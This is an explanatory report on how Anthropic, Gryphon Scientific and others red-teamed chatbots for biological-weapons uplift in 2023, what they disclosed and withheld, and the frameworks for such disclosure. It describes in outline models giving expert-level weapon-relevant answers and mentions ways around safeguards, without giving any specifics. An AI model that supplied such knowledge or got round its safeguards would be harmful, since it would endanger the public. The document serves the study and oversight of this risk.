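# Undisclosed red-team findings in government briefings on AI and biological weapons

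## What were US officials told about AI and biological weapons in 2023?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, including much about biology. In 2023 some of the people who build and test these models began to worry that a chatbot could coach someone through making a biological weapon, and they told the US government. The best-documented case involves Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity consultancy it hired to test its models. Between April and December the heads of the two firms briefed officials, addressed senators and published short accounts of their work. They made their conclusions public but withheld most of the evidence, which Anthropic called highly sensitive.

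Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to get harmful output or behaviour from an AI model. Expert red-teamers can find out whether a model gives dangerous answers and whether those answers are right, but red teaming alone cannot show how much the answers would help an attacker who already has a search engine and a library. This added help is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Measuring it requires a control group of participants who attempt the same task without the model.

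The secrecy is meant to avoid an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A list of the weapon-making questions that a chatbot answers well, along with its answers, could help someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic and Gryphon therefore produced an undisclosed finding, meaning that they announced a conclusion but withheld the methods or data behind it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August 2026 that officials increasingly fear AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create, and that the White House is trying to strengthen its safeguards against biological attack. The White House had a biosecurity team of as many as 30 people by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, but staffing cuts early in the second Trump administration depleted that expertise.

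### A box of test tubes

Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande, is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq. He ran the firm for more than 20 years before moving to Deloitte Consulting, according to the transcript of *Building Resilience* (2025), a Brookings Institution policy event where he appeared. He wrote in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) that Anthropic first approached the firm about red teaming. Gryphon had worked with developers of both leading and niche language models since February 2023, using staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology.

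Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that, about two months into that work, Casagrande took a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to a briefing for White House officials. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The summary of a companion podcast, Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, places the briefing in April 2023, in a secure building next to the White House. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives a conflicting account in which the geneticist Kevin Esvelt questioned the chatbot and packed the tubes, and a colleague took them to the meeting.

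In the Times version, the chatbot was ChatGPT. If that is right, the box of test tubes shown to officials did not come from work with Anthropic's model. The box was evidence that a chatbot had given a recipe and that someone with expert training had gathered the ingredients. It did not measure uplift, because it gave no indication of whether the same person could have done as well with a search engine, or whether a novice could have done it at all. The public learned of the episode from press reports more than a year later.

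### Two days in July

Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised concerns about AI and biological weapons in testimony on 8 March 2023. On 21 July, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, announced voluntary commitments at the White House, one of which was security testing for biological risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described research on these risks to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, and the company published a blog post about the research the next day.

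In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei wrote that certain steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and its experts had asked whether AI systems of the time could fill in some of the harder steps. He wrote that they could, but "incompletely and unreliably", and described this as the first, nascent signs of risk.

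Anthropic's blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), gave slightly more detail. It reported that current models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied but frequent in others, which Anthropic did not name. The company thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with internet access alone, and do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

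The experts tested Claude through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public version. Anthropic reported that changes in training had meaningfully reduced harmful outputs, and that automatic filters could make it harder for an attacker to extract the chain of expert answers they would need. It had already put both into its public model. The red team's findings were therefore closer to a worst case. They showed what someone might get from a model whose developer had taken no such precautions, or from a stolen model with those precautions removed.

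Both documents were more alarming about the future. Amodei wrote that a straightforward extrapolation to the systems of two or three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI could supply every step it still lacked, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Anthropic worried in its post that the risks, "if unmitigated", might arrive in two to three years rather than five or more. Both were forecasts about unprotected models, not predictions that attacks would follow by 2026.

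At the hearing, Amodei did not always attach the condition about guardrails to his forecast. His spoken statement, included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), repeated the forecast almost word for word without it. Answering a question later, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than a "substantial risk". Near the end he named 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", but this time he added that trouble would follow if nothing was in place to restrain AI systems. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, had said when he opened the session that several witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

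A senator who only heard Amodei's oral statement would have come away with a firmer prediction than one who read his written testimony. The difference may not have been deliberate, since short oral statements leave out details, and Amodei mentioned Anthropic's own mitigations moments after giving the forecast.

Amodei supported the extrapolation with a general argument about computing. He wrote to the subcommittee that the power of an AI system roughly tracks the product of three quantities: the number of chips used to train it, growing two- to fivefold a year; their speed, doubling every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, doubling yearly. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over the two to three years of the forecast. Amodei gave no figure linking this growth to any particular step in making a weapon. Anthropic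 wrote in its post that it had found "indications" that larger models were more capable in this area, but it also gave no numbers.

In its own post, Anthropic pointed to a second gap. Its description of two effects as "likely small" is a claim about uplift, but it still wanted to measure how much a model speeds up progress towards harm compared with, for example, a search engine. The experts had built quantitative tests of what the model knew, but on the published account, estimating what an attacker would gain from that knowledge was a matter of judgement.

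Anthropic disclosed that it had spent more than 150 hours over six months on the exercise with "top biosecurity experts", equal to a little under four weeks of full-time work for one person. Neither July document names Gryphon or gives the number of experts.

Amodei wrote that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a fuller private briefing to any interested senator. Anthropic had already briefed a number of people in government and at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". He did not name them or say how many there were, so the public learned how they reacted but not what they had heard. Their reaction is some evidence, since some of them presumably knew the field, but the word "disquieting" does not show whether they were reacting to a measured result or to a few frightening transcripts.

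At the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned a conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic did its testing. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, contrasting Anthropic's specialists with another company that, as he recalled, had basically used graduate students. Amodei agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high. He also wanted Congress to require safety tests before companies release new models, and to pay for research on how to do such tests properly. No senator asked, on the record, what the experts had measured.

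### More method in December

Little new information became public in the autumn. In November, two days after the White House issued an executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of AI-formulated bioweapons. Anthropic declined to comment further on its experiments for Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), but Casagrande told the outlet that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science.

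On 6 December, Casagrande gave a written statement to a closed-topic forum on AI risk that Senator Chuck Schumer had convened. He presented it as a high-level summary of what he could share publicly. It is only a few pages long, but it contains far more information about how the red team worked than anything Anthropic published in July.

Gryphon had written several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge at every stage from choosing a biological agent to using it as a weapon. The team asked the models each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Casagrande added that one colleague with postdoctoral experience in the relevant kind of laboratory had rated the models' help with common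 technical problems as postdoctoral level.

This adds some detail to "incompletely and unreliably", but the measurement is still coarse. If a model gets a question right seven times out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 35 and 93 per cent because of sampling error. Ten tries are enough to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that nearly always does, but too few to distinguish most of the rates in between. Those rates matter because a novice who cannot tell a good answer from an invented one may get little from a model that is right half the time.

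Gryphon worked with the developers to test versions of the models that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. In a test of "more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times", the earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that if his team had done the study a year sooner, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that if it had waited another year, models that could truly aid misuse might already have been on the market.

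Casagrande reported a measured trend, whereas the July argument about chips had been general. The wording leaves open whether 10,000 is the count for each question or for all of them together, but either sample is large enough to estimate a success rate to within a few percentage points. Casagrande did not give the rates. With samples that large, even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant, so a reader can conclude from "significantly" that the models were getting better, but not how fast. He also did not explain how the simulation worked or who or what marked the answers.

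Casagrande also acknowledged in writing that the red-team study alone did not determine whether the knowledge was enabling, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. RAND had run an experiment with Gryphon to investigate these questions. Several teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a leading language model and others with only the internet. The teams with the model did significantly better on the operational part of the plan, but there was no significant difference on the scientific part.

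That was the only result with a control group in any of these documents, and it was much less alarming than the test tubes. Casagrande called it preliminary because there were few teams. He thought the scientific result might be explained by models making too many errors to support a long technical project, or by participants, many of them new to chatbots, using them badly. He expected both problems to fade as models improved and users learned. He may be right, but that is a reason to expect uplift later. He summarized the existing evidence by saying that "no sufficiently large, empirical comparisons have been done" to establish how much language models could help a malicious person.

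### What stayed private

The table lists what each round of disclosure contained. The private column has little detail because Anthropic described its briefings only in general terms.

| | Public | Offered in private briefings | Never released, as far as the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony and post, July 2023 | The conclusions and the two-to-three-year forecast; more than 150 hours with experts over six months; testing without the public version's monitoring tools; the general kinds of mitigation | A "more detailed" account for any interested senator; details of the findings for government and other AI labs | The areas in which models often gave expert-level answers; the quantitative tests and their scores; the size of the effect judged "likely small" |
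| Casagrande's statement, December 2023 | Gryphon's role; several dozen questions, each asked at least ten times; the test on simulated earlier versions; an outline of the RAND experiment and its preliminary result | No offer in the statement | The full set of questions and answers; the marking standard; success rates for any question; the measured gap between earlier and later versions |

As a qualification to the last column, later slides on the California State Assembly's website include a single model reply credited to a Gryphon red-team study, so at least one fragment of Gryphon's material is public. The slides don't identify the study. A single reply also doesn't give a success rate, and readers would need those rates to check either "small" or "growing" in Anthropic's claim.

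## Which details were too dangerous to publish?

Anthropic called the details of its 2023 findings "highly sensitive" without explaining which details it meant. Some obviously fit the description, such as a model's correct answers to questions about making a weapon. The danger of publishing the percentage of correct answers is less clear. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers have a theory of when true information does harm, and AI developers and outside researchers have since turned parts of it into guidelines for reporting safety tests. A reader can apply those guidelines to each detail of the 2023 study.

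### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the standard list of these harms in *Information Hazards* (2011), sorting them by how information travels and by the damage it does. Three of his categories matter most for AI and biological weapons.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from the general idea alone, because a well-prepared person can work out the rest from it, and sometimes just from learning that the thing is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. There are so many ways to do harm that someone who wants to do it has to search for an effective one, and publicity shortens the search. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders get at concentrating on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their discussions become to an attacker.

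Two historical cases offer some support, and neither involved leaked instructions for making a weapon. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought the weapons useful and began developing its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

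Most of the attention hazard in the 2023 warnings came from the part that Anthropic chose to make public. When the head of an AI company tells the Senate that chatbots may soon help people make biological weapons, would-be attackers learn that chatbots are worth trying, and withholding the test scores does not undo that. Anthropic may well have been right that a public warning was worth the attention it drew. But publishing the test scores would have added little to that attention, so Anthropic would need some other reason for withholding them.

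Bostrom pointed out that secrecy can also attract attention, because an enemy who notices a cover-up may take it as a sign that the hidden idea is worth having. He listed ways publication could cause harm but did not try to weigh any of them against the benefits of openness, so his list does not show when to withhold information.

Lewis and colleagues came closer to a method when they proposed judging biological information by how much capacity for harm it adds to what is already widely available. Many attacks need several pieces of information, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Information is also more dangerous if it can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or skill. The danger can rise or fall as technology changes.

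The puzzle comparison suits chatbots well, since Anthropic noted that causing harm often means combining many accurate pieces of information. Gryphon's full set of questions, with the correct answers, would reveal far more than one answered question, which is only a single piece.

The danger of publishing a detail also depends on who the likely attackers are. Publishing easy facts adds little risk if the attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know those facts already. But a large number of unsophisticated attackers may not, and even an easily rediscovered fact can remove an obstacle for them. Amodei had warned the Senate about "a much larger set of actors", so by this reasoning Anthropic had to be careful even with answers that any virologist could have supplied.

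Lewis and colleagues thought that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They added that information which clarifies the size of the hazard is therefore very valuable. A measured success rate is one example, so the argument for caution also supports releasing some of the numbers.

One of their cases shows the harm that too much caution can do. In 2013 researchers reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralize a new toxin. They published without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. The decision severely limited the number of research groups that could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, they contradicted the original report on both how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Withholding the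 sequence had made these errors harder to discover.

### When one person can decide

The owner of a withheld detail can still release it later, but nobody can take it back once it is published. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, and a stronger one when several people hold the same information.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why with a simple model. Suppose N people could each publish a finding, and each will do so only if they think it would do more good than harm. Publishing has a true value V, which nobody knows, and each person's estimate equals V plus a random error. If V is negative, nobody should publish, but each person has a probability p of wrongly estimating that it is positive. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake and publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

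If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of publishing, V, is −1, then the chance p that any one person publishes is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one person publishes is about 50 per cent in a group of four and about 82 per cent in a group of ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person determines whether the information gets out, even when the group's average judgement is sound.

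Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The proposed remedy is for each person to allow for the possibility that they are the optimist. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 instead of zero, and each of four people only if theirs exceeds 1. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes this argument and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

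The model also works in reverse, as its proponents admit. If everyone has to agree before anything is published, the most pessimistic party decides. Suppose publishing would do good (V = +1) and two parties each hold a veto. The same arithmetic gives a 29 per cent chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. Anthropic and Gryphon both held evidence from the 2023 study, and if each could veto publication, the public saw only what the more cautious of the two allowed.

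In 2026, Kevin Esvelt, the geneticist linked to the box of test tubes, gave The New York Times some of his conversations with chatbots made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He held back others because he felt they were too dangerous to share. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that one of the shared chats covered a way of dispersing biological material, another ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and a third contained a recipe for a new toxin.

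Esvelt is well qualified to make that judgement, but readers of the article can't tell how he made it or why he considered the toxin recipe safer to share. Sharing a transcript with a reporter is also less risky than printing it, and the public description is only a sentence long. Esvelt, who has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, wants AI companies to censor a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users, so his selection also served as evidence for a policy he favours. Another expert with the same transcripts might have released more of them or none at all.

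*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, since demonstrating a weakness in practice can make the information hazard worse. A written briefing would have involved fewer steps than the box of real ingredients, though the ingredients were unassembled and the audience was small.

Institutions can avoid leaving some of these decisions to one person. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), researchers at RAND propose that project leaders assess the hazard before submitting a proposal, again within eight weeks of starting work, and once more at the end. Project leaders score probability and impact on five-point scales, and a grid converts the two scores into one of four ratings, from no risk to critical risk. A high rating might mean publishing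 without the methods or data and, in rare cases, stopping the work. Managers and an independent review body check the project leader's answers. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme still relies heavily on self-regulation.

### What developers think they should publish

AI developers have drawn up their own scheme through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information from a biological safety test into 18 kinds and places each in one of three tiers. Its general rule is that developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. In the table below, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models.

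| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that may move depending on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | Research question; scientific field; general method; participants' background; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations | Models tested; sample tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key contractors | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis of results; techniques for enhancing the model's performance |
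| 3. Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, including government agencies where appropriate | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The last column contains much of what a sceptical reader would want to see. A developer can publish nearly all of it if a model does badly on the tests, but may publish little more than an overall risk level if the model crosses a danger threshold. Withholding the details is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but the most alarming claims can then have the least public evidence, and the developer decides when to withhold the details.

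Some experts argue that developers should disclose more of everything when they make what the Forum calls an "inability safety claim", meaning a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers have already looked for the capability and not found it, so the details are less likely to help an attacker, and outsiders need them to review the claim. In 2023 Anthropic judged the added danger from current models to be "likely small", which resembles an inability claim, but it also warned that the danger was growing, which does not. The experts' argument would support releasing the evidence for the first claim.

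The Forum is an industry association with commercial reasons to prefer discretion, and parts of its scheme favor it. Many of the experts wanted developers to disclose publicly how they enhance a model's performance for a test, for example by giving it extra tools. The Forum put this information in the trusted-network tier because the experts did not reach a consensus. It also wants the detailed methods of uplift studies to stay within trusted networks or remain private.

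However, the Forum recommends disclosing more about the main findings than Anthropic or Gryphon did. It says reports should give a model's accuracy, the performance of any human participants and the limits of the study. This advice is more persuasive coming from the developers' own association, which is unlikely to have underestimated the case for withholding information.

Government evaluators start from a more open position. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by members of the AAIMES Network, an international group of public AI institutes, recommends maximum transparency by default. It recommends withholding hazardous datasets, techniques that could help an attacker, and test questions that might leak into the training data of later models. Evaluators who withhold a hazardous dataset would instead explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps provide some synthetic examples.

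### What a reader needs in order to judge a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues at institutions including the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, has the most detailed list. Its 28 criteria, grouped under six headings, are based on what an outsider would need to judge a developer's test results.

| Heading | Number of criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
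| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat that the test addresses; which scores would suggest that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer, redacted if necessary |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; how the answer key was made and checked; who or what graded the answers, how, and with what agreement |
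| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to bring out the model's full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Representative scores, such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The number, qualifications, scores and working conditions of the people compared with the model; if there were none, the reason and another point of comparison |
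| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast of near-term performance; the time allowed for considering the results before release; notable disagreements |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so only 23 apply if, for example, people grade the answers and the developer compares the model with human participants. A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for supplying the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets the whole standard. They score only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

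The three lead authors each expanded a colleague's earlier checklist, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a nearly finished version on two recent model reports to see whether they would give similar scores.

During the consultation, McCaslin and colleagues changed or dropped criteria that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. Experts, some of them at AI companies, have therefore checked the remaining criteria for hazards, though commenting on the draft does not mean they endorsed it. A criterion that is safe for most tests could still be dangerous for a particular one, so the team lets developers withhold a detail without penalty if an independent body sees it and publishes a statement about it.

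This first version of STREAM covers benchmarks on chemical and biological topics. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to matter for red teaming too, but warn that they are not sufficient for it and some may need adapting. Gryphon's study falls between the two, because its experts probed the model freely, as in ordinary red teaming, but it also used a fixed set of questions, asked repeatedly and checked for accuracy, which works much like a benchmark.

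### The 2023 study, item by item

Neither scheme existed in 2023, so Anthropic and Gryphon broke no rule by leaving details out. The schemes still help estimate how dangerous each omitted detail would have been. The table sorts 15 details of the study, including its work on earlier model versions. Some placements are judgement calls, particularly in the middle group.

| Hazard | Detail | Forum tier | Does STREAM ask for it? | Public by the end of 2023? |
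|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Experts' qualifications | 1 | Yes | In general terms, without the number of experts |
| Low | Number of questions | 1 | Yes | Approximately |
| Low | Times each question was asked | 1 | Yes | A minimum |
| Low | Hours of expert work and safeguards switched off | 1 in outline | Yes | Yes |
| Low | Comparison with a search engine | 1 | Yes, or a reason for its absence | The red-team study did not settle this, as Casagrande acknowledged |
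| Low | Who marked the answers and how often they agreed | 1 in outline | Yes | No |
| Depends on the result | What counted as an accurate answer | 1 | Yes | No |
| Depends on the result | Exact model versions | 1 | Yes | No |
| Depends on the result | Overall accuracy rate | 1 | Yes | In words only |
| Depends on the result | Gap between earlier and later versions | 1 | Not specifically | In words only |
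| Depends on the result | One sample question, redacted | 1 | Yes | No |
| Depends on the result | Success rate for each topic | 2 | No | No |
| High | Full set of questions | 3 | No | No |
| High | The models' accurate answers | 3 | Only a sample, redacted | No |
| High | Ways around the safeguards | 3 | Not if a third party sees them | No |

Anthropic and Gryphon withheld ten of these details or described them only in words. Three of the ten are dangerous to publish on any reasonable view: the questions, the accurate answers and the ways around the safeguards. None of the guidelines would have required either firm to publish those three.

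There is also a good case for withholding the success rate for each topic. An attacker who knew which topics a chatbot handled reliably would know which of its answers to trust. This may be why Anthropic did not name the areas in which its model often gave expert-level answers.

The case for withholding the exact model versions is weaker. Gryphon worked with several developers, and a public ranking of their models could have led attackers to the least guarded one. But the Forum generally favours naming a model that is already public, and Anthropic had added protections to its own public model by the time it published its post.

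A redacted sample question would have shown readers roughly how hard the test was. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that hides the pathogen and one other key detail but leaves the structure of the task visible. In its own workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, however, Gryphon looked for the misuse scenarios that most needed preventing, and Casagrande wrote that one was a language model reconstructing redacted information from sensitive scientific documents. If that concern is right, blacking out a few words might not be enough. A made-up question of similar difficulty would avoid the problem.

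A full marking key contains the right answers, so publishing it would be as dangerous as publishing the answers. But it would have been safe to reveal how many people marked each answer, how often they agreed, and whether a partly correct answer counted as accurate. Without these details, readers cannot tell what "accurately" means in Casagrande's statement.

Of the details left out, the accuracy rate and the gap between earlier and later models are the hardest to explain by their danger. Neither number contains any biology. Publishing them might have drawn attention to chatbots, but Casagrande had already written that the models could answer almost every question accurately at least some of the time. That statement gives an attacker most of the encouragement a percentage would, while a scientist trying to judge the claim would have gained much more from the percentage. Lewis and colleagues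 recommend disclosing information in whatever way most favours good actors over bad ones. By that test, the numbers should have been published before the statement.

Some of what Casagrande published looks more sensitive than what he left out. He described the kinds of help that models could give to trained scientists and to people with less training, and he listed several misuse scenarios from the workshops. He gave the scenarios only as headlines, with much less detail than the full threat models that the Forum would keep within trusted networks, and he listed them to stop people from taking too narrow a view of the risk. Still, a list of promising ways to do harm is a better example of an attention hazard than an average score.

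### Other reasons for silence

The danger of publishing therefore explains nearly all of the firms' reluctance to disclose what the models said, but rather little of their reluctance to disclose how well the models did. Neither firm necessarily had something to hide. In 2023, companies had no shared guidelines for such cases, and a cautious company that is unsure which details are safe may withhold all of them. The findings also appeared in a blog post and a short statement to senators, not in technical reports, and some of the numbers may have been too rough to publish.

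Commercial confidentiality is another possible reason. Bostrom's list includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival obtains a firm's valuable knowledge. Gryphon was building tests for several AI developers, so its questions and marking scheme were presumably worth money, and publishing them would have given them away. Anthropic may not have wanted to publish a score on biological weapons that customers or competitors could quote against it. The Forum cites both proprietary concerns and misuse as reasons for keeping training data private.

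In their 2023 accounts, neither firm gave a commercial reason for withholding details, and there is some evidence against one. Anthropic reported that it was sharing its findings with other AI labs as well as with government, which a company mainly worried about competitors would be unlikely to do. However, Anthropic did not disclose how much the other labs saw.

Another reason for withholding details applies only to the test questions. The AAIMES Network points out that published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have seen the test. Gryphon wanted developers to be able to keep testing their models, so it had good reason to protect its questions even if they had been harmless.

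Several of these reasons have weakened with time. The Forum suggests that developers could share a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. On a 12-month schedule, developers could have shared weaknesses specific to mid-2023 models more widely by mid-2024. Correct instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after a company retires a chatbot, so the questions and answers may need to stay private indefinitely. Neither firm appears to have released the accuracy rates, the marking rules or the measured gap between model versions, though the models involved are now more than three years old.

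## What could outside critics not check?

In November 2023, a little over three months after Anthropic announced its findings, an anonymous blogger called 1a3orn looked for public evidence that chatbots could help people make biological weapons. The evidence mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall these models after release and users can remove their safeguards.

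In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) checked the citations about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and 1a3orn thought that none of the citations gave good evidence for this. The best were to statements by Anthropic, but 1a3orn objected that nobody outside the company could see the data behind them. That is slightly too strong, because Gryphon had helped to produce the data and Anthropic had briefed officials on it, but it was true of anyone likely to criticise the claim in public.

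### Two tests for a warning

1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict a model because of biological weapons should meet two conditions. The principle of substitution requires evidence that the model can or will supply information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as on the internet or in textbooks. The blocker principle requires evidence that a lack of information is a significant part of what stops attackers. With atomic bombs, for example, the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

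1a3orn went too far in reasoning that, if other obstacles make up 99.9 per cent of the difficulty, a chatbot can remove only the remaining 0.1 per cent. An attacker has to get past every obstacle, so the chances of getting past each one multiply. Suppose someone has a 10 per cent chance of learning what they need and then a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory. Their overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 50 per cent, the laboratory remains much the harder part, but the overall chance rises to 1 in 2,000. That is still small, but five times what it was.

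Readers also challenged the principle of substitution. A researcher at SecureBio, the biosecurity group, replied under the post that language models are useful because they are "basically cheap domain experts" who can explain difficult ideas to beginners. Another reader pointed out that small inconveniences put people off, so a model could add to the danger even if all its information were public. These are good objections to testing whether the information exists elsewhere. A fair test would compare how much time and effort people need with and without the model. 1a3orn answered that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology would help an attacker about as much as a tutor in weapons, so making a model refuse questions about weapons would achieve little.

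Specialists disagree about the blocker principle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, told Semafor that each stage of the work needs different highly trained experts. She thought a model might replace some of their work but could not replicate what people learn by hand in a laboratory. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sponsored by the US State Department, likewise argues that skill in handling living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining materials. It adds that much or all of the information is available to anyone with above-average search skills, but cites no measurement of this.

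RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* takes the opposite view. It warns that safety assessments that rely on the need for hands-on knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security, and gives the example of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult technical work, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and can change as people work with it.

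Anthropic's study might have helped to settle some of this. The table lists what a critic needed to know.

| Test | Fact needed | Public record at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The topics on which the model often gave expert-level answers | Anthropic withheld them |
| Substitution | How quickly the same people could find the answers without the model | Neither firm reported a comparison from the red-team study |
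| Substitution | Whether "internet access" included textbooks and academic journals | Anthropic did not specify |
| Blocker | Why the experts thought their questions covered real obstacles | Casagrande called them "critical knowledge gaps" without giving the reasoning |
| Blocker | Whether someone with the right answers could act on them | The red-team study did not settle this |
| Both | The size of the effect that Anthropic judged "likely small" | Anthropic gave no figure |

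Anthropic kept some of these facts private, and others may never have existed because nobody had done the experiment. In November 2023 a critic could not easily tell which facts belonged to each group.

### The missing search comparison

1a3orn asked whether Anthropic's experts, who spent more than 150 hours with the model, had also spent 150 hours searching the internet for the same knowledge.

In July, Anthropic was already claiming that AI had an advantage over internet access, but it listed the comparison with search engines under "Future Research", as "a very important experiment to repeatedly run". This suggests that the company had reached its judgement before measuring the effect, although "repeatedly" could mean that it had run an earlier trial it did not mention.

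A month after 1a3orn's post, Casagrande supported that reading, calling the lack of large comparisons a "major shortcoming of our work so far". He wrote that such experiments would show definitively whether AI tools lower the barriers more than conventional information technology does. Critics had therefore been asking for a measurement that the experts did not have, apart from RAND's small trial. Anthropic has since run trials with internet-only control groups, which *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes.

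Amodei had made the stronger claim to the Senate that certain steps involve knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. If that is right, and the model could reliably supply the knowledge, it would pass the substitution test. Naming the steps would have been dangerous, but Amodei could safely have said who had searched for the knowledge, for how long, and with access to which libraries. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether the knowledge was unavailable or the experts only believed it was.

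### How a judgement became a citation

Seger and colleagues used Anthropic's findings twice. They first reported Anthropic's view that unprotected models could speed up an attacker, along with its caveat that the effects were "likely small today". But their quotation leaves out the preceding words "we think that", which makes a judgement look more like a measured result.

In the next paragraph, they recommended that policymakers assume the next generation of models could be capable enough to cause specific extreme harms. Their reasons were the pace of AI progress, the difficulty of verifying that a system is safe, and the failure to prevent harms from existing models. Anthropic's finding was one of several pieces of support for the recommendation, but it was the most specific evidence about biology in that passage.

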